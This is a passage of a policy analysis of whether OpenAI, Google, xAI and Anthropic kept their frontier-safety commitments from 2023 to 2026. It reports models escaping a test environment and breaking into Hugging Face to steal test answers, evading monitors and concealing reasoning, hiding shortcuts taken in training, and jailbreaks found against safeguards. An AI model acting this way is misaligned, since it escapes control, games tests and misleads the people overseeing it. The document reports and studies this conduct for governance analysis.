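OpenAI has a partial defence for each of the three exceptions. GPT-4o's card dealt largely with its new voice features, which reached users only at the end of July. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was at first available only to subscribers on the most expensive plan, and OpenAI published its card when it offered the tool to more people. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* noted that GPT-4.1 drew criticism for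 having no safety report. OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one.

The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o and deep research. Those findings came out twelve weeks after GPT-4o and three weeks after deep research, so the promise evidently allowed for some delay. The promise also let OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models.

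### A dispute over one table

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating led to the first serious dispute about whether a release complied with the framework.

The framework lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this wording "ambiguous". OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

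The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Writing for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

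The framework's wording favours the critics' reading. It mentions autonomy in the column that explains the danger, but the column listing the required safeguards doesn't make them conditional on autonomy. OpenAI can point to another table, which requires a report on misalignment when a High model has long-range autonomy. But that table covers every kind of High model. If autonomy were the only trigger, OpenAI would have had no reason to list misalignment safeguards again only under cybersecurity.

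OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A US government team that tried the model found that it kept making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours, though that isn't the same as running an attack unaided. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would be inadequate if the framework required safeguards. OpenAI probably broke this promise as it was worded on release day.

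### Safeguards that came on as planned

The same release also shows the framework working. OpenAI had no definite proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but the model passed all three relevant tests and OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High. OpenAI therefore switched on the safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest features. Three months earlier, it had judged a similar model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be below High in cybersecurity but had applied its High safeguards for biology.

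OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough to release the model, although testers had found ways around them. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past the safeguards, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop one. OpenAI argued that such methods were hard to discover, that monitoring would catch many people who used them, and that it could fix new ones quickly.

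In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several safety experts thought the models must have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, accepted that the definition left room for doubt, because the flaws the models used may not have been of "all severity levels". OpenAI wouldn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical, but later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

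OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Staff had focused monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which they considered the most dangerous.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a different model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical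 on 1 September and released it two days later.

OpenAI did accept a costly delay, but the framework probably required more. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, yet it continued smaller-scale work. It could argue that Astra had no Critical rating until 1 September. In February, however, the same kind of uncertainty had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and turn on the safeguards against misuse.

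OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the published version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes in general terms what the Critical safeguards had to achieve and reports some encouraging results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI set the standard for adequate safeguards at about the same time as it decided that Astra had met it.

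OpenAI's reporting was better. On release day, it published the system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which includes unfavourable results. According to the summary, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

### Two forecasts from December 2023

A forecaster reading the first version of the framework could have asked whether, through the end of 2025, OpenAI would publish safety results for every major model by its release day, and whether its safety requirements would still apply whatever its rivals did. The answer to both is no. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's results by its release day, so the first answer holds even if deep research and GPT-4.1 don't count as major models. The rival clause lets OpenAI's requirements depend on what its rivals do.

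The first question doesn't cover how well OpenAI tested the models. It seems to have tested all its frontier models in some way, but outsiders can't tell whether it repeated the tests each time effective compute doubled, as the 2023 version required.

| Model | Reports on release day | Mark | Requirements regardless of rivals | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Yes, because a report is cheap | Wrong | No, because strict rules become costly as rivals catch up | Right |
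| Routines | Not always, because the process is new | Right, on thin evidence | Yes, because rules tend to carry over | Wrong |
| Factions | Unclear | No prediction | Unclear | No prediction |

The unitary-actor model does better at predicting test times, which fell as competition grew, but OpenAI had never promised a minimum. The model's rating on safety reports can be disputed, because finishing GPT-4o's system card first would have delayed the launch, which took place the day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition might well explain the launch date, but it doesn't explain why the card took another twelve weeks, when publishing it promptly would have spared OpenAI some criticism with little downside.

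The late reports look more like the result of a routine. The first flagship to go through a new process got its system card late, and the later flagships in the table got theirs on release day. The other exceptions were products outside the usual category, a tool released gradually and a model that OpenAI classed as below the frontier. The monitoring gap in July 2026 was similar, since the escaped model was doing a kind of work that staff hadn't put on the list. A forecaster in 2023 could have expected early problems with a new process, but not these particular gaps.

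The factional model makes no prediction because the public evidence at the time was mixed on which faction was stronger. Three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman had just lost their seats, but OpenAI had also just given a new safety team a formal role in every major release. The departures from its safety teams came later.

The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases high-risk AI fits the unitary-actor model well. Strict requirements put a company at a greater disadvantage when a competitor can win customers by ignoring them, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to growing pressure to release models quickly. The timing also fits, because OpenAI wrote in the revision that its models would soon be able to create severe risks, and two months later it was preparing safeguards for models approaching the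 High capability threshold in biology. OpenAI had weakened an unconditional requirement shortly before it expected to have to meet it, so the requirement belongs in the "revised away" category.

Another explanation, involving less calculation, is that OpenAI copied the clause. Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision, and OpenAI's footnotes credit Anthropic for the format of two reports and Meta for some of its criteria for choosing risks. Organisations often borrow ready-made solutions, as Cyert and March would have expected. Copying may explain the wording, but OpenAI still had to decide that it wanted the freedom to adjust.

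OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause so far. In August 2026 it slowed Astra, even though Anthropic had said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast "a bit of a script flip". A single actor weighing the risks might also have slowed down, because the Hugging Face breach had made another accident look more likely and more damaging, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine AI companies five days before the Astra announcement. A forecaster who looked only at competition would have expected OpenAI to press on.

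OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, the same problem as in the prisoner's dilemma over testing times.

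## Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Like OpenAI, Google and xAI have published safety reports late. In 2025 each released a flagship model weeks before publishing its safety report. Writing such a report is a small burden compared with holding back a model or giving up a fifth of the company's chips, so a promise to publish one should be among the easiest to keep.

The two companies are run very differently. Google employs well over 100,000 people. One division, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, and other parts of the company handle policy and many of the products that use Gemini. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has dominated it since.

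Neither company had explicitly promised to publish a report on release day. Both signed the Seoul commitments, which include public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model. Google, but not xAI, had also promised at the White House to publish a report on every significant new model. Publication by release day is still a reasonable test, because a report is most useful before people start relying on the model.

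### Google's "experimental" model

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and commits Google to testing for them. Google therefore met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework with about nine months to spare.

Google was slow to publish its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025, according to TIME, and called this first version "experimental". On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card, Google's name for the safety report, was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card, according to Fortune (2025).

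Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "generally available", its term for a finished product. That report appeared in late June, three months after the public first got access to the model.

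Google had a reason for working this way, since an experimental model may change before the final version and a full report on it could soon be out of date. If every early version needed a full report, Google might release fewer of them or write thinner reports. But the "experimental" label describes how finished a model is, and people can misuse an unfinished model too. Google also said it had finished testing before the release, so it should have had enough material to publish a short model card on the first day.

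In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) accused the company of breaking the transparency paragraph of the Seoul commitments. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned that a dangerous race could follow if leading companies treated such promises as optional. The signers also wanted to know who had tested the model, since Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them.

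Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google thus at least partly answered the question about testers, but not the complaint about the delay. "Kept late" seems the fairest category for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

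A similar dispute followed in 2026. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini spend longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch.

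A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people had used it for seven days without a published report. The inference is plausible but unproven, since some of the improvement may have come from longer thinking. Google may also have kept its promise to test the model, because the rule Gallagher quotes covers running evaluations and sets no deadline for publishing them.

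Google has become more open in some ways. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), it described a training mistake after which a model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left the mistake out.

### xAI's draft and its deadline

xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework on 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened. In the draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months", which made 10 May the deadline. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", so it didn't apply to Grok 3, which xAI released the following week. xAI also said that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks, but it hadn't yet done so.

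Most of the limits in the draft were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The Midas Project (2025) listed xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the Seoul promise. xAI then missed its own deadline too, as *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that week.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models. There was no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out eight days later. Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated for the same service, and more likely to produce harmful content.

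The final framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August. The framework came out 102 days after xAI's own deadline, and the card came out 42 days after Grok 4. The card was xAI's first, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong.

By then xAI had dropped the draft's placeholder limits on dangerous knowledge and skills. Grok 4 scored above all five of those in this table:

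| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory skills) | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (dangerous biological knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (errors in laboratory instructions) | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 30% | 43% |

These scores don't show that xAI broke a promise. The percentages were only examples, and xAI may have meant them to apply with the safeguards on. Some were also unrealistic, since according to the draft the best models had already reached 35.4% on the virology test by January 2025.

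In the final framework, xAI (2025) instead limited how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That rate is arguably a better measure of the danger to the public, because it depends on what users can get from the model. But the questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

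Grok 4 scored 43% on the MASK test, within the 50% limit on dishonesty in xAI's framework. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The rule made no such exception, so xAI probably broke it.

### Safety staff and founders leave

In September 2025 xAI fired Devin Kim, an engineer who had joined in 2024 and risen to a leadership position. Kim sued in June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he was about to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. The lawsuit claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, flouted Musk's directives. Ba allegedly said that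 "AI will kill us all anyway" (Bloomberg, 2026). Neither xAI nor Ba immediately responded to requests for comment.

Ba, who led research and safety, and another co-founder, Tony Wu, left in February 2026. By then half of the founding team had gone, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Norman Mu, who had led the safety team while it produced xAI's first framework and model cards, had also left. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. By 28 March all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly gone (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Musk said xAI was "not built right the first time around".

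Other former employees blame Musk for the neglect of safety. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an article in The Verge, quotes one who called safety "a dead org at xAI" and another who said the company had let the safety team go. One former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder. Musk responded to the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

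These accounts conflict with Kim's, but they could all be partly true. Musk may have wanted tests for catastrophic risks while objecting to limits on offensive or sexual content. Kim also has a legal claim to win, and the anonymous employees may have had grievances. The difference matters for forecasting. If Musk didn't want safety work, xAI's record reflects its owner's wishes, but if he did want it and Ba ignored him, even a dominant owner couldn't make his company follow his instructions.

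### xAI's reporting in 2026

By the end of 2025, the law had become an important influence on xAI's safety documents. xAI (2025) replaced its framework on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated that the new version complied with that law. xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June 2026 that uses terms from the EU's Code of Practice.

The June version is stronger in one respect, because xAI now says it will develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the severe risks are acceptable. But xAI has removed the two rules that were easiest to check, the limits of 1 in 20 restricted questions and half the answers on MASK. The new version also doesn't promise to publish safety reports, although SB 53 requires at least a summary.

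xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers dangerous weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI published it after the safety team's leader and nearly all the founders had left. That is awkward for the factional model, under which reporting should suffer when the people who care about it lose power. The routine may have outlasted the team, or the law may have given xAI a reason to keep it. But a system card can appear on schedule even if the company does less to act on its results, so it isn't good evidence that the safety work itself survived.

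SpaceX has since absorbed xAI's AI work into a unit called SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the unit laid off about 60 people who had worked on image and video generation, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. More reorganisation makes it harder to know who will be responsible for the next safety report.

### A forecast from the Seoul summit

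Neither Google nor xAI published safety results by release day for every flagship model it released from May 2024 through the end of 2025. A forecaster asked in May 2024 whether each company would do so would have been right to say no.

| Document | Test date | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 25 March 2025 (release) | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 model card | 9 July 2025 (release) | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
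| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 (own deadline) | 20 August 2025 | 102 days |

The framework isn't part of the question, but its delay shows that xAI could be late even when it chose the date.

The unitary-actor model wrongly predicts that Google would publish its safety report on time. A report costs a company of Google's size almost nothing, and a late one brings bad press and angers lawmakers. Google published the results three weeks later, so fear that they would put customers off doesn't explain the delay.

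The model makes the same prediction for xAI and is wrong again. Musk had presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI, so a late report should have hurt its reputation more than most. The model can still explain the delay if we assume that Musk didn't value that reputation. This assumption isn't absurd, because he had also promoted Grok as willing to answer questions that other chatbots refuse. But a forecaster who adopts it only after seeing the delay is choosing a goal to fit the outcome. It would be fairer to use the assumption to make a new forecast, that xAI will publish what the law requires and little more. xAI's record since the end of 2025 broadly fits that forecast.

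The routines model predicts delays where one department has to hand work to another. At Google, researchers test the AI model, other staff check what the company can say in public, and product teams want to launch. Google had published technical reports with its first Gemini models, so a forecaster would have expected most later reports to be on time. But a company with a 90% chance of meeting each deadline has only a 43% chance of meeting eight in a row. The routines model therefore predicts at least one late report, though an outsider in 2024 had little evidence of where the delay would occur.

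Later evidence supports this explanation. Google had tied its full report to general availability, which came months after people could use the model. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. Neither proves that the card was waiting for an employee to act on it, and executives may have knowingly accepted the delay.

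The prediction for xAI is simpler. In May 2024 the company had been publicly known for less than a year and had never published a model card, so the best guess was that it would keep releasing models without one, which it did until August 2025.

The factional model is of little use for either company. In 2024, outsiders couldn't tell how much influence Google's safety researchers had over launch dates. At xAI, nobody inside the company seemed able to overrule Musk, so there was hardly any bargaining to model.

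| Model | Google | Mark | xAI | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | On time, because reports are cheap | Wrong | On time, for the same reason | Wrong |
| Routines | At least one late, because several departments are involved | Right, on thin evidence | Late or missing, because it had no procedure | Right |
| Factions | Unclear | No prediction | Depends on what Musk wants | No prediction |

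A single late report is enough to make the answer "no", which favours whichever model predicts that things will go wrong.

### Whether one owner makes a company predictable

A company with a dominant owner should be easier to forecast in one way, since the forecaster has only one person to understand. Musk also says a lot in public. A forecaster studying Google would have to learn about dozens of executives, most of whom say little about how they settle disagreements.

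But mistakes about a dominant owner cause larger forecast errors. In the invented company from the bargaining example, misjudging the chief executive's position by 20 points moved the forecast by 7.5 points, because other people had influence too. If the chief executive had all the influence, the forecast would move by the full 20. A dominant owner can also change their mind without persuading anyone else, so a good forecast may suddenly become outdated.

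An owner also doesn't control everything done in their name. In February 2025, users found that someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee and said Musk "was not involved at any point". If that is right, knowing exactly what Musk wanted wouldn't have helped anyone predict the change. Kim's allegations about Ba describe a similar problem higher up in the company.

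Google said it would publish its full report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and the report appeared within about three months. xAI said how long its framework would take, then took more than twice that long. So in 2025 Google's announced plans were a better guide to its behavior than xAI's were, though Google had given itself more flexibility by not naming a date.

None of this shows that ownership caused the difference. xAI was also younger, much smaller and trying to catch up with its rivals, any of which could make a report late. Google isn't a clear example of divided control either, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half of the shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet, though they leave more decisions to others. Both cases are well known because the companies were late, so they can't show how often either kind of company is on time.

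Grok 4's card took 20 days longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Even if ownership made no difference, one of the two would almost certainly have taken longer, and without other information there was an even chance that it would be xAI's.

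## Anthropic's scaling policy: safeguards built, pause pledge withdrawn

Anthropic kept one of the main promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and withdrew another. It had promised to have strong safeguards in place before releasing a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, and it activated them in May 2025. It had also pledged to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. The same company made both promises in the same document, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that make Google and xAI hard to compare.

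Much of what outsiders know about the policy's history inside Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky. He led the 2026 rewrite, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Karnofsky is frank about the old policy's flaws, but he was the main advocate of the change he describes.

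### The promises of September 2023

Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level is a set of safeguards, and more dangerous models need a higher level. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

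Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, warned that reaching the higher levels was "not just a procedural matter" and might take research breakthroughs. The company therefore committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, is less tentative and describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting "unilaterally".

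### Getting departments to work together

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, meant to keep people from misusing the model, and a security standard, meant to keep them from stealing it. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic built classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material about weapons.

Anthropic first applied the full standard to Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that its modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the model wasn't that dangerous, though it hadn't proved that it was. More than nine months later, after helping to fund a large laboratory trial, the company still had no clear answer.

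Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Researchers had to invent a good classifier, and other people had to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep it fast and inexpensive to run, and update it as those systems changed. Anthropic also had to respond to customers whose harmless questions it blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sell Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same checks.

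These jobs belonged to departments with different managers, and many of the people involved were busy with other work or disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of them would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak because many parts had to work at once.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, helped prevent this. The officer took part in many of the decisions that could weaken the safeguards and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what the standard required. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards were good enough. When staff later proposed a change to the classifiers or a new exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

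This is close to what Allison meant by a routine, except that leaders created it to make departments do something new. By contrast, OpenAI named no one responsible for supplying the chips for its compute pledge. Karnofsky is unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse was worth the effort. He is much more confident that a written policy with an official responsible for it can get a large company to do things it would otherwise do badly.

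### What "secure" meant

The security half went less smoothly, partly because people at Anthropic disagreed about what they had promised. Some thought the standard required stopping even a skilled engineer with permission to use the model's weights from stealing them, while others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders at all. Karnofsky thought the first interpretation was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have satisfied the second without some of its most demanding measures.

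One such measure was a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. To take an invented example, if a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on them drew attention away from ordinary security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

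Just before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that was easier to meet. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the attackers it had to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state.

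Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, reproduced in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so guarding against them would hardly change the risk. The argument is plausible and might have persuaded people a year earlier. But the company made it in the same month that the standard came into force, so it looks more like Anthropic adjusted the target to match what it had managed to build. By the categories used for the other cases, Anthropic kept the deployment half of ASL-3 for its public products and revised away part of the security half.

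Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise at about the same time. In 2023 it had committed to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. A forecaster who read the changelog that spring would have known that the company was approaching ASL-3 without having settled what the next level would require.

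### Eleven months without filters for contractors

Anthropic later found a gap in the safeguards it had built under the policy. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside firms had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

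The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could discover the problem from the usual records. Anthropic then had an AI model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people were trying to break the safeguards.

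The policy allowed lighter protection for safety testing and for users Anthropic had good reason to trust, but since version 2.0 it had required access controls and monitoring in those cases. The contractors' conversations were not monitored, so Anthropic probably broke its promise for this group.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised that, even acting alone, it would maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. Protecting models against theft by governments, which most readers had taken to be part of ASL-4, became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic said it would argue for this protection but "cannot commit to following" such recommendations alone.

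Two new kinds of document partly replaced the pledge. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The report covers some models that the company uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving the safeguards, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and having AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to report whether it meets them.

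Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors, two of which could require a delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained | Match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary |
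| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The first two promises depend on Anthropic knowing a lot about rivals' unreleased models, which it seldom will. Even Karnofsky expected these two promises to do little good or harm as written.

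Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of protection and could lower it if its rivals didn't keep up. It now starts with a lower level and will raise it if its rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. A forecaster who expects rivals to be careless should predict less protection under either version, but only the old one would have required Anthropic to do something conspicuous to lower its standards.

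### Karnofsky's year-long campaign

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining the company full time, and it took a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds, which concerned advanced biological weapons and the automation of AI research, within about two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same.

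He thought this was already affecting the company's judgement. If Anthropic decided a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it might have to stop while its competitors kept going. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that the models weren't capable enough, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, though he would have had a strong motive to overlook them.

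A company might have evidence of a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A careful company will assume that it has if the consequence is a month of extra security work, but the same people will want much better evidence before they say so if the consequence is a two-year pause. A severe penalty can therefore make the company less likely to admit that the penalty applies.

Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic was near a threshold in its policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. But it admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its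 own aims. Version 3.0 removed the obligation, though Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on much the same subject.

In its official explanation, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could show that a model might be dangerous but not that it was, so the results were a weak argument for getting others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

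An executive was blunter with TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic and Karnofsky describe the problem of competition differently. In version 3.0, the company calls it a "collective action problem", which resembles the prisoner's dilemma over testing times. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to get ahead and would have no interest in a joint one. An agreement with its main rivals might bring the pledge back if the company is right, but Karnofsky's view implies that it would take a law.

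His explanation also doesn't settle why the change came when it did. He says that fading hopes for strong regulation didn't prompt it, because they had faded some time before, and that he didn't think the risk from existing models was high. He mainly wanted to fix a badly designed policy. He thought that waiting until Anthropic had almost reached a threshold would have sent a worse signal to other companies, and he expected that moment to come fairly soon. This is a sensible reason to act early, but it also means that Anthropic removed the pledge because its most influential adviser on the policy expected the company to have to keep it soon.

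### How binding the pledge had been

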